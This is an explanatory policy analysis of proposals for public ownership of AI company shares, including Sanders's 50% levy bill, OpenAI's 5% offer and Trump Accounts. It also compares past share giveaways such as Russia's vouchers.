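A public fund of AI shares would resemble Norway's or Alaska's fund, except that it would start with shares instead of oil revenue. The government would hold stakes in companies that develop AI or build its hardware, and would pay the income to citizens or spend it on services. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed such a fund for the United States without deciding how to fill it. In June, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would fill one with half the shares of every large AI company.

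### Five ways to get the shares

Suppose an AI company has 100 shares worth $100 each, so the whole company is worth $10,000. The government makes it issue 100 new shares and give them to a public fund for free. The company is still worth $10,000, but it now has 200 shares worth $50 each, and the fund owns half of them. Someone with 10 shares now owns 5% of the company instead of 10%, and their shares are worth $500 instead of $1,000.

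If the government instead pays $100 for each new share, it also ends up with half the company. But the company now has $10,000 in new cash and is worth $20,000, so each share is still worth $100. The old owners have a smaller percentage of a more valuable company and have lost no money, because taxpayers paid for the fund's stake.

| Method | New shares for the fund | Value of each share afterwards | Who bears the cost |
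|---|---|---|---|
| One-time levy of 50% | 100 | $50 | Existing owners |
| Levy of 2.5% a year | 2.6 in the first year | $97.50 after the first year | Existing owners, every year |
| Donation of 5% | 5.3 | $95 | Existing owners, if the company agrees |
| Purchase of 5% | 5.3 | $100 | Taxpayers, who pay $526 |
| Levy on later issues | One for each share issued to others | Depends on how many it issues | Mainly existing owners, when the company raises money or pays staff in shares |

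Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed the yearly levy in 2021 under the name American Equity Fund. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the main rule, that companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own 22% of each company after 10 years, 40% after 20 and half after about 27. An investor whose shares would otherwise return 7% a year would get about 4.3%.

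The closest American precedent for a purchase is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government converted grants into 9.9% of the company at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. President Donald Trump has since boasted that the stake grew from $8.9 billion to over $60 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. But Intel was struggling when the government bought in, while a fund that bought AI shares at late-2026 prices would be paying in advance for much of the companies' expected success.

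### OpenAI's offer and the talks in Washington

OpenAI's plan, published on 6 April 2026, proposes a public fund that would invest in AI companies and businesses that adopt AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the first money would come from. Its introduction to the plan, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

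Altman was more specific in private. He first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, and in June 2026 he asked to meet Sanders. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but couldn't support Sanders's figure of 50%.

By early July, Altman's figure was 5%. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a stake of that size, and that he wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's. The companies would donate the shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that amount each year, every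 American would get about $6 annually.

Trump liked the general idea. On 5 June he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes he was discussing as voluntary, unlike Sanders's compulsory levy. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred equity to cash payouts. Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with the shares, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are individual investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

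Anthropic has supported wider ownership in principle. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an Anthropic paper that argues for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", and Sanders's bill quotes the company on the merits of a sovereign wealth fund. However, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the Trump administration had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Anthropic declined to comment.

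In July the talks were still at an early stage, none of the other companies had indicated they would take part, and a deal might have required an act of Congress. Anthropic's stock market listing in November has probably made a donation harder. Before the listing, the company's owners were mainly its founders, staff and large investors. Now a gift of new shares would also dilute the stakes of people who paid $83 a share a few weeks ago, and some of them might sue.

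If Congress doesn't pass Sanders's bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

### What Sanders's bill would require

The bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would work as follows:

1. *Coverage.* The levy applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware such as chips, advanced robotics, or large AI models. A model counts as large if its developer used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.
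2. *Separation.* A company that also has other businesses must split off its AI business within 90 days.
3. *First levy.* The company issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds 50% of every class.
4. *Later levies.* Whenever the company issues shares to anyone else, including its own staff, it issues the same number to the Treasury.
5. *Control.* A commission of seven people votes the shares and puts as many directors on each board as those votes allow.
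6. *Payments.* Congress may spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs.

A company that hands over too few shares would owe enough additional shares to bring the Treasury's stake to 60%. The bill also has rules against moving abroad. For example, it would generally treat an AI company that reincorporates in another country as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it.

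The rule about share classes would affect a company like Anthropic, where two special shares give the founders and a trust most of the control. Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second share of each kind to the Treasury, so its founders could no longer outvote everyone else.

The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Each commissioner would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents who wanted to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

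The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. Earning a good return for citizens isn't on the list. Its directors could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. This would make the fund a less reliable source of income, though some people will see it as the best part of the bill.

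### Can the fund pay everyone $1,000?

Sen. Bernie Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year at first, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,015 for each of some 345 million people. That is about the same as Alaska's 2025 dividend and equals 1.7% of a $60,000 wage. Paying each person $10,000 at the same 5% rate would require a fund of about $69 trillion.

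The $7 trillion is much less certain. Half of OpenAI at its March valuation is $426 billion, or 6% of the total. Most of the rest has to come from chipmakers and from the AI businesses of large technology companies. Many of those businesses don't trade separately, so nobody knows what they would be worth after a forced split.

The bill also doesn't guarantee the payment. The 5% is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would need to pass another law to spend it. Congress could divide the money between cash payments and health care, education, housing or the environment. Households would therefore be in the same position as Alaskans, whose legislature has decided the size of the dividend each year since 2017.

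Even if Congress approves the full amount, the fund needs $350 billion in cash, but it owns shares. Private shareholders own the other half of each company and would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion.

Several of the best-known AI companies had no profits to pay out when Sanders announced his plan. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites internal projections that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was on track for its first profitable quarter. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn far more, so the fund would receive some dividends. If dividends averaged 0.5% of the shares' value, the fund would get $35 billion, or about $100 a person.

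The government could make up the difference in other ways, but each has a cost:

- *Larger dividends.* The commission could press companies to pay out more, but that leaves them less to invest. Companies that lose money would have to borrow or issue more shares to pay a dividend.
- *Selling shares.* No payment may require the fund to sell, though the bill doesn't seem to stop the commission from choosing to. Raising $350 billion would mean selling nearly four times as much stock every year as investors bought in Anthropic's listing. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years.
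- *Borrowing.* The Treasury could borrow the money and count on the shares to rise. This works for as long as they gain more than the interest on the debt.
- *Taxes.* Congress could pay for the dividend out of general revenue, but households would then be receiving an ordinary transfer.

A fund that bought its shares with borrowed money would have an even bigger problem, because interest would take most of the payout. If the government borrowed $7 trillion at 4%, it would owe $280 billion a year in interest. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, which would leave $70 billion after interest, or about $200 a person.

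Sanders's office also claims that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If the shares fell by half and stayed there, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and the payment would drop to about $500. The bill averages the fund's value over one year, whereas Alaska uses five, so a crash would reduce household payments much sooner.

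### Would companies still invest?

A levy on existing shares can't undo investments that companies have already made, because the data centres are still there and still worth running. The damage comes from rules that affect future investment, most of all the requirement to match later share issues.

In the 100-share example, the fund owns 100 of the company's 200 shares, and each is worth $50. The company wants to raise $1,000 from new investors to build a data centre that will be worth exactly what it costs. The new investors know that the company has to give the fund a free share for each one they buy, so they will pay only $45 a share. The company issues about 22 shares to them and another 22 to the fund. The fund's stake rises from $5,000 to $5,500, and the old private owners' stake falls from $5,000 to $4,500.

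The existing private owners break even only if the data centre is worth $2,000, twice what it cost. They would rather the company turned down any less profitable investment, or paid for it with a loan or past profits, which don't trigger the levy. A profitable chipmaker can easily fund investments this way, but a young AI developer that loses money often can't, so the rule would favour the largest companies. It would also double the number of new shares a company has to issue when it pays its engineers in stock.

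The rule is meant to keep the fund's stake at 50%, but the fund doesn't need free shares to protect the value of that stake. If the company sold 20 shares at a fair price of $50 with no matching levy, the fund would own 45% of a larger company, and its shares would still be worth $5,000. It would lose only some of its voting power. A right to buy new shares at the same price as everyone else would protect that voting power with much less harm to investment.

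The $200 million threshold causes a similar problem. The owners of a $5 billion start-up with $190 million in annual sales would lose $2.5 billion if sales grew by another 6%. The levy, which Sanders describes as a one-time tax, applies once to each company, so every successful newcomer eventually has to pay it. An investor who puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups gains 50% overall if nine fail and the tenth returns $150 million. If the levy takes half of the winner, the investor gets back $75 million and loses 25%.

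Investors may also fear a second levy. Once they have paid for a factory or a data centre, it will still exist if the government takes part of it, so a promise not to impose another levy is hard to believe. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. If investors think there is a 10% chance each year of another 50% levy, they expect to lose 5% of their investment a year, which is more than the 4% real return assumed for shares in earlier examples.

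Korinek and Lockwood show that, in theory, a surprise tax on existing wealth does less economic damage than a permanent tax on the ordinary return to capital. But they reject the surprise tax as impractical, because of time consistency and because people would regard it as expropriation. They favour public ownership of AI shares, but they describe governments buying stakes with tax revenue. Their argument therefore supports a public fund more than it supports Sanders's way of financing one.

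Supporters of a levy can reasonably reply that AI companies may earn far more than they needed to promise investors, for example because a few of them dominate the market. Korinek and Lockwood call these excess returns rents, and taxing them doesn't discourage investment. A levy of 2.5% or 5% might fall mostly on rents, but a 50% levy on every company that passes $200 million in sales seems unlikely to do so.

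Sanders could also reply that he doesn't want AI companies to invest as fast as they can. He says the public must be able to slow AI down. That position is coherent, but slower investment would shrink the fund and its payments.

### Would the courts allow it?

A donation or a purchase raises few constitutional questions, because the company agrees to it. A compulsory levy would almost certainly end up in the Supreme Court.

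Opponents could argue that the levy takes private property, which the US Constitution requires the government to pay for. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. Opponents could also argue that the levy is a direct tax on property. Congress has to divide a direct tax among the states by population, which would make little sense for a levy on a few dozen companies.

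The bill tries to avoid both arguments by calling the levy an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", since Congress has broad power to tax business activities. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate income as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But an excise usually depends on how much business a company does, whereas this levy depends on how many shares it has. A company with $201 million in AI sales gives up a 50% stake, the same as one with $200 billion.

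No close precedent settles the matter. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies that Americans own, but said it wasn't ruling on taxes on wealth. A smaller levy would face the same legal questions, though judges might more readily see it as a tax. Until the case was over, nobody would know who owned half of the AI industry, so a careful government would hold off on spending the money.

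### Can the government regulate companies it owns?

The government already decides which AI models companies can release. Export controls forced Anthropic to disable two of its models for most of June 2026. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Reports of OpenAI's 5% offer appeared six days later.

Shares would give the government a financial reason to approve a model it might otherwise block. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, warns in Quartz against any deal that makes the government "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules". If a safety rule lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion, a government with 5% of the company would lose about $4 billion, and one with 50% would lose about $43 billion. Households would have a similar conflict of interest. If the same rule lowered the value of the whole $7 trillion fund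 by 10%, each person's payment would fall by about $100.

The government already has some of this conflict because it taxes profits. It can collect $21 in federal corporate tax from each extra $100 of profit a company makes. Owning 5% of the company would entitle it to about $4 of the remaining $79, and owning 50% to about $40. A 5% stake therefore adds little to the government's financial interest in AI companies prospering, while a 50% stake roughly triples it.

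A small stake can still affect how a government treats a particular company. Engadget points out that Trump was calling for the resignation of Intel's chief executive until the government got its shares. This is one case, and Trump takes an unusual interest in share prices, but other companies would notice such a change. An AI developer might decide that friendlier treatment is worth giving up 5% of its shares.

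If the government took the same percentage of shares from every leading developer, as Altman suggests, it would have no reason to favor one of them, but it would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers in which it owns no shares.

Other critics worry that the government would have too much influence over AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of government and business and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. The concern is worth taking seriously because the seven commissioners would have half the votes at nearly every large American AI company. The bill requires their votes to be published every quarter, which would make abuses easier to see but wouldn't prevent them.

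### Should the fund's shares carry votes?

Households would receive the same dividends from voting and non-voting shares. Votes affect what AI companies do and, to some extent, how much they pay out.

Sanders wants the fund to have votes, and he told Altman that the public needs 50% to have decision-making power. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a decision but not force one through, because the result would be a tie if all private shareholders voted the other way. It could stop a merger, for example, but couldn't order a company to pay a dividend. In practice, it would win more often, because many small shareholders don't vote.

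Using the votes to slow AI down could also conflict with another part of the bill, which bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. The clause is meant to stop the government from running the industry as a cartel. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, so if the commission voted for a six-month delay at all three, a court might well call that coordination. Delaying only one company would mostly help the other two.

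Non-voting shares would remove the commission's influence over companies, which would address much of Sacks's objection. Purser's objection would remain, since the government would still gain from a higher share price. The fund would also have no say over dividends, but with a 5% stake this hardly matters, because 5% of the votes would rarely change a result, especially at a company whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

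A government that mainly wants control can get it without owning much. A "golden share" is a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration already has stakes of various kinds, including golden shares, in about 20 private companies. The government could hold a golden share in each AI developer and put non-voting shares in a fund for households. Separate agencies could then manage the two, and the people responsible for the fund's income would have no part in safety decisions. The president and Congress would still oversee both, so the separation would only be partial.

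### What if AI companies fail?

Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government a reason never to let these companies fail. The bill forbids the fund from using its own money to rescue an insolvent company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget. Legislators would face a lot of pressure to do so if a collapse would cut a payment that 345 million people receive.

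Whether a stake in companies losing this much money would itself be a bailout, as Lichtenberg suggests, depends on how the government gets the shares. A company that donates 5% of its stock receives no cash to help pay its bills. But if the government buys $42.6 billion of new shares from a company, the money can cover several years of losses, so the purchase could amount to a bailout if the company is in trouble.

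A fund that holds only AI shares would also rise and fall with one industry and have the same weaknesses as a household portfolio of only AI companies.

OpenAI's proposal addresses this by investing the fund in a broad range of companies. If AI companies contribute their own shares, the fund can diversify only by gradually selling them and buying others. A fund that sold a tenth of its remaining AI shares each year would still have about a third of them after ten years. By then, Sanders's fund would own about 17% of each AI company and would no longer be able to block decisions. Congress would therefore have to choose between safer payments for households and a public veto over AI.

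## What would giving every person an investment account achieve?

A government that collects shares for the public can put them into accounts in people's names, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to do with stakes in AI companies. Each person would own a specific number of shares, and Congress wouldn't have to approve a payment every year. The United States has had such accounts for children, called Trump Accounts, since July 2026, but proposals for adults are far more expensive.

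### Who gets an account, and who pays for it?

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels want every citizen to have an account in a wealth fund, but they leave most of the design open. They list several ways to fund it, including employer contributions, public money and a "data dividend" from companies that profit from people's data. Using 2021 data, a consulting firm estimated that a 1% tax on such revenue in California would raise $434 million a year. That is about $11 per Californian. These companies have grown a lot since then, but even ten times as much would be only about $110 per person.

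The government could lend each child $1,000 instead of giving it, and take the $1,000 back without interest when the child turns 18. If the account earns 5% a year after inflation and prices rise by 3% a year, the child keeps about $1,800 in today's money, compared with $2,400 from a gift. The government would have to decide who pays the difference if the account is worth less than the loan.

The Universal Capital Plan, published by Rutgers University, applies Louis Kelso's employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) method to the whole country. *Implementing Universal Capital Accounts in the U.S* (Attenborough, 2022) proposes a national trust that would use loans and grants to buy new shares from large companies, then credit the same number of shares to everyone with a Social Security number. Companies would have to pay out at least 90% of the earnings on these shares. In the paper's example, a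 company earns $10 a share and pays $2 a share to its ordinary shareholders and $9 a share to the accounts.

The borrowing works only if the shares pay more than the loans cost. If a share costs $200, a $9 dividend is a return of 4.5%. A trust that borrowed the $200 at 4.5% would spend the whole dividend on interest and could never repay the loan unless the dividend grew. Attenborough therefore expects grants to cover much of the debt. Ordinary shareholders might also object, because they would leave $8 a share in the company for investment while account holders would leave only $1, though each share would give its owner the same fraction of the result.

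In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons that could buy shares through mutual funds. People would receive dividends in ordinary money and could switch between funds, but they couldn't sell their shares for cash. Garman's "supershares", which Growiec and colleagues describe, would give everyone an equal claim on a public fund to which large companies must contribute part of their market value.

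The AI homestead proposal from CSIS has no share accounts. It would offer training vouchers, insurance for people who lose jobs to automation, rights over personal data, and cheap access to compute for local businesses and schools. AI ventures with federal support would have to give their workers shares. The insurance could pay a displaced worker much sooner than a long-term investment account, but the other parts might provide little income.

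| Scheme | Who gets a stake | Who funds it | When can they turn it into cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardels's adult accounts | Adults who vote | Large listed companies, in shares | After at least 20 years |
| Roemer's coupons | Every adult | The state, from existing companies | Never |
| Rutgers plan | Everyone with a Social Security number | Lenders, donors and taxpayers | No rule for individuals |
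| Trump Accounts | Children under 18 | The federal government, donors, families and employers | From the year they turn 18 |
| Connecticut baby bonds | Babies whose births Medicaid covers | The state | Between 18 and 30, for approved uses |
| UK Child Trust Fund | Children born from September 2002 to early January 2011 | The state and families | From 18, for anything |

### Should people be able to sell their shares?

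Suppose every adult receives $25,000 of shares that pay $1,000 a year. Someone who loses a $60,000 job can sell the shares to replace five months' wages, or keep them for the yearly income. For a person who is behind on rent, selling is the sensible choice. But if 5% of the remaining owners sell out each year, 64% of people will have sold their shares after 20 years. Mass layoffs would make this worse, because many people would have to sell at the same time, probably at low prices and to buyers who are already rich.

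Selling shares also changes who gains from high prices. *Unequal Ownership* (Eldar and Van Loo, 2025) cites evidence that some of the rise in corporate profits has come at the expense of consumers and workers. If an AI company overcharges every household by $100 and all households own equal shares of it, each gets the $100 back as profit. A household that has sold its share still pays the $100, but the buyer gets the profit.

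The ban on transfers that Growiec and colleagues favour would have to cover loans too. Otherwise, a lender who wants a 20% return might offer an owner $5,000 in exchange for the $1,000 a year that a $25,000 asset pays. The owner would in effect have sold the asset for a fifth of its value. Trammell and Ho point out that Americans already can't borrow against their Social Security.

Inheritance would also concentrate ownership, though more slowly. An only child would inherit two stakes from their parents, while each of four siblings would inherit half a stake. Under Roemer's plan, shares return to the state when their owner dies, and the state can give them to new adults. In the United States, about 3 million people die each year and more than 4 million turn 18, so returned stakes would cover roughly three-quarters of what new adults need.

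But someone who can't sell, borrow against or bequeath their shares has something close to a pension. They can't use the shares to start a business, move to a city with more jobs or get through an emergency. One compromise would let people withdraw a limited amount while they are unemployed. If the limit were 10% of the balance a year, someone with the $25,000 stake could withdraw $2,500 in the first year and, ignoring returns, would still have about $14,800 after five years of withdrawals.

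How strictly to limit selling probably depends on the size of the stake. If people sell $2,400 accounts, ownership of the economy hardly changes, so there is little reason to lock the accounts. A stake large enough to replace wages needs much stronger protection, because its owner may have no way to earn another one.

### How Trump Accounts work

Congress created these accounts in July 2025 as a type of individual retirement account (IRA). The main rules are:

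- *Eligibility.* Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one. The regulations that the Treasury and IRS have proposed set stricter conditions for a one-time federal deposit of $1,000. The child must be a US citizen born between 2025 and 2028, and an adult must request the money.
- *Contributions.* Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, with the limit rising with inflation. Employers can provide up to $2,500 of that. California Insider's *Treasury to Deposit $1,000 Into Each Eligible Trump Account* explains that money from governments and charities doesn't count towards the limit if it comes through the Treasury.
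- *Investments.* The money goes into funds that track broad indexes of American shares, with fees of at most 0.1% a year. The law excludes indexes of a single industry, so a family can't choose a fund of AI companies. The default fund tracks the S&P 500.
- *Withdrawals.* Children generally can't withdraw anything before January of the year they turn 18. After that, the usual IRA rules apply. Withdrawals are mostly taxable, and the penalty for early ones is 10%, with exceptions for expenses such as university and a first home.

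Parents had opened about 10 million Trump Accounts by the end of September 2026. The Treasury opened another 60 million automatically on 1 October, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). White House figures for 1 December, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), show just over $9 billion in 27 million accounts, which leaves about 43 million empty.

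Most of the money came from Michael Dell, who founded the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan, who put $250 into each of almost 25 million children's accounts. Families and friends added just over $1 billion.

Only about 1.7 million children have received the $1,000 federal deposit, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026). The Treasury justified automatic enrolment by arguing that children shouldn't miss out "merely because no adult completed an election", but an adult still has to claim the account and request the deposit. The law requires this request, so the Treasury may not be able to drop the requirement alone.

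The programme is only five months old, and parents claimed nearly a million accounts in the last five days of November. FitzGerald (2026) reports in *Does Your Child Have A Share Of The $6 Billion Sitting Unclaimed* that there is no deadline for claiming an account. But waiting reduces the final balance. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 deposited when a child is five grows to about $1,900 by age 18, compared with $2,400 if it is deposited at birth.

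Elon Musk plans to give every account one share in his company SpaceX in January. The gift would be worth about $10 billion, or $143 per child, and would also go to the 43 million children whose accounts are empty. If the Treasury leaves the gift in SpaceX shares, those children would have their entire balance in one company, although the programme otherwise requires broad index funds.

### What $1,000 becomes

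An account that starts with a deposit of S and receives c at the end of each year is worth this much after 18 years, at 5% a year after inflation:

S × 1.05^18 + c × (1.05^18 − 1) / 0.05

| Deposits | Value at 18, in today's money | Yearly income at a 4% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| $1,000 at birth | $2,407 | $96 |
| $1,000 at birth and $250 a year | $9,440 | $378 |
| $1,000 at birth and $5,000 a year | $143,069 | $5,723 |

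The federal deposit alone would replace about two weeks of a $60,000 wage. Politicians have promised far more. The Office of Rep. Taylor's *Trump Accounts* projects that $1,000 could reach about $243,000 by age 55, which assumes a return of about 10.5% a year and ignores inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $243,000 will buy what about $48,000 buys now. At the 5% real return used in the table, the $1,000 would grow to $14,600 in today's dollars.

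President Trump has predicted balances of $50,000 or more at age 18, according to 6abc's *Trump touts Trump Accounts for children as 'transformative'* (2026). At a 5% annual return, a family would have to add about $1,700 every year to reach that amount.

Few families seem likely to contribute the maximum of $5,000 a year. In the first five days, 60% of personal contributions were below $100 (Datoc, 2026, *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days*). A child whose family contributes the maximum would have 59 times as much as one with only the federal deposit. The accounts do little to narrow this gap, though some of it would exist without them, because a family that can spare $5,000 a year would probably have invested much of it elsewhere.

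Employer contributions widen the gap further. Fortune's *Trump accounts for kids get funding boost from Dalio and BlackRock* (2025) reports that BlackRock, an asset manager, promised $1,000 for each eligible child of its employees. Several other companies made similar offers. A parent who loses a job to AI could lose this benefit along with the wage.

When a reporter asked whether the programme favours the wealthy, Bessent replied that the Dells weren't giving money to wealthy families. Their gift does exclude areas with high median incomes, but $250 given to a five-year-old grows to only about $470 by 18. First Focus (2026), a children's advocacy group, wants the federal government to make automatic contributions targeted at low-income children. That would narrow the gap more than another gift of the same total size that gave each child an equal amount.

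### What Connecticut and Britain did differently

Connecticut gives more money to fewer children. Since July 2023 the state has invested $3,200 for each baby whose birth is covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Parents don't have to apply. About 15,000 babies qualify each year, which costs the state around $48 million. If each investment grew 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth $7,700 when the child turned 18 and $13,800 at 30. Recipients can spend the money on education or training, a home or business in Connecticut, or retirement savings.

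Targeting would also allow larger deposits for the same federal spending. Giving $1,000 to all 3.6 million babies born in a year costs $3.6 billion. If that $3.6 billion went only to the four in ten whose births Medicaid covers, each would get $2,500.

Automatic enrolment gets children into the programme, but they still have to find the money as adults. Connecticut's first recipients won't turn 18 until 2041, so nobody knows how many will claim, but Britain's Child Trust Fund suggests that many may not. The government gave each child at least £250, or £500 in poorer families, and opened an account if the parents didn't. Of the 3.8 million accounts that have matured since 2020, about 827,000 were still unclaimed in September 2026 (Paudel, 2026, *60 million children got Trump Accounts*). The unclaimed accounts held £2,310 on average, or £1.9 billion altogether.

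Families move, letters get lost, and some young adults don't know they have an account. Paudel suggests tying each American account to the child's Social Security number and checking contact details every year. For the problem of parents who never fill in a form, he points to Israel, which has made monthly deposits since 2017 for each child who receives child allowance. About a third of parents of children born in 2023 never chose a fund, so the money went into a default one.

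Berggruen and Gardels overstate the case when they call the British scheme a clear success at encouraging saving. They cite the fact that its 6.3 million accounts were worth £9 billion in April 2023, though the government had contributed only £2 billion. If the government's money grew by 6% a year for 15 years, it would account for about £4.8 billion of the total. Some of the rest probably came from families who would have saved for their children anyway.

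The coalition government that took office in 2010 stopped the payments and closed the scheme to children born after the start of January 2011. Britain had a large budget deficit after the financial crisis, and ending the payments saved about £500 million a year. It helped politically that nobody lost money they already had. Existing accounts stayed open, and families could keep adding to them. Children born later could have a tax-free savings account called a Junior ISA, but the government put nothing in it.

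### Too late for today's workers

A baby born in January 2025 can first withdraw from a Trump Account in January 2043. A parent who loses a job before then can't withdraw the child's money, even the part the parent contributed from wages. Someone who is 40 now would be 57 when the first children with a federal deposit turn 18.

An adult who needs the income now would have to receive the whole stake at once. The table compares the cost of giving that stake to about 270 million American adults with the $74 trillion of shares that households own.

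| Stake per adult | Yearly income at 4% | Total cost | Compared with all household-owned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $1,000 | $6.75 trillion | 9% |
| $100,000 | $4,000 | $27 trillion | 36% |
| $400,000 | $16,000 | $108 trillion | 146% |
| $1.5 million | $60,000 | $405 trillion | 547% |

Giving everyone the smallest stake would cost about as much as Sanders expects his whole fund to be worth, and would pay about as much as his fund. Providing everyone with an income of $16,000, roughly the poverty line for a person living alone, would take more shares than American households own. If AI raised returns to 20%, a stake of $80,000 could pay the same $16,000, and the stakes would cost $21.6 trillion in total.

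A government could build up the stakes gradually through the 2% yearly levy that Gardels describes, which would give the accounts a third of the companies after 20 years. If the companies' total value stayed at $74 trillion, each adult would then have about $91,000, enough to provide $3,600 a year. If the levy started in 2027, nobody could withdraw before 2047.

Gardels also suggests copying Australia's superannuation system while most people still have jobs. The system requires employers to pay into an investment account for each worker. Contributions of 12% of a $60,000 wage would grow to about $91,000 in ten years, assuming a 5% real return. But the contributions would stop when the job ended, as they do with a 401(k).

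Aiming the money at people who lose work would be much cheaper than giving every adult a stake. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* proposes this for rideshare drivers replaced by driverless cars. Cities would require operators to pay 15% of their fares into a trust governed by the drivers. The trust would divide the money between immediate income, shares in the platform and diversified investment accounts.

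Suppose each driverless car takes in $100,000 a year and replaces two drivers. The trust would receive $7,500 per driver, though only part of that could go toward rent. Payments could start as soon as the cars did. However, the plan works only if cities can attach conditions to operating permits and identify the displaced drivers. Both would be much harder in the case of a paralegal whose employer simply buys an AI subscription.

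## What happened when governments gave shares to whole populations?

Russia and the Czech Republic in the early 1990s, and Mongolia from 2011, gave most of their citizens shares or a way to get them. The United States did the same in 1971 for Alaska Natives. The four schemes had very different rules about selling the shares.

| | Russia | Czech Republic | Alaska Natives | Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
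| People | Up to 148 million | About 8 million | About 80,000 | 2.8 million at first |
| What each received | A voucher with a face value of $25 | 1,000 points to bid for shares | Usually 100 shares in a regional corporation | 1,072 shares in a coal company, officially worth about $750 |
| Could they sell? | Yes, immediately | Not the points, but the shares | No | Only to the state |
| Who had control ten years later | Business groups, managers and the state | Often a single large owner | Native shareholders | The state |

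### Russia's vouchers

Russia's government began offering vouchers to its 148 million citizens in October 1992, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. A voucher cost 25 roubles and had a face value of 10,000. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* lists three uses for a voucher: buying shares in your own employer, bidding for shares in another company at auction, or investing in a fund. People could also sell their vouchers. Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago* notes that Russian vouchers, unlike Czech ones, didn't carry the holder's name.

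It was hard to know what a voucher was worth. In a typical auction, a company divided a block of shares among everyone who bid. If it offered 100,000 shares and people bid 5,000 vouchers, each voucher bought 20 shares, but if they bid 50,000, each bought two. Most companies also chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares, at a price based on old book values that inflation had made tiny, so outsiders were bidding for what was left.

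In March 1993 a voucher sold for as little as 3,950 roubles, about $6 and less than a week's average pay. At that price, all the vouchers together were worth under $900 million. A year later a voucher cost almost 50,000 roubles, or nearly $30, but the price fell to 20,000 in June 1994. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* reports that the price began to recover after President Boris Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993, and jumped by 50% in a day when he extended the expiry date.

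Many people couldn't wait for a better price for their vouchers because consumer prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, destroying most families' savings. An estimated 30% of Russians sold their vouchers for cash and 46% invested them, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*. Some people traded theirs for vodka or flour.

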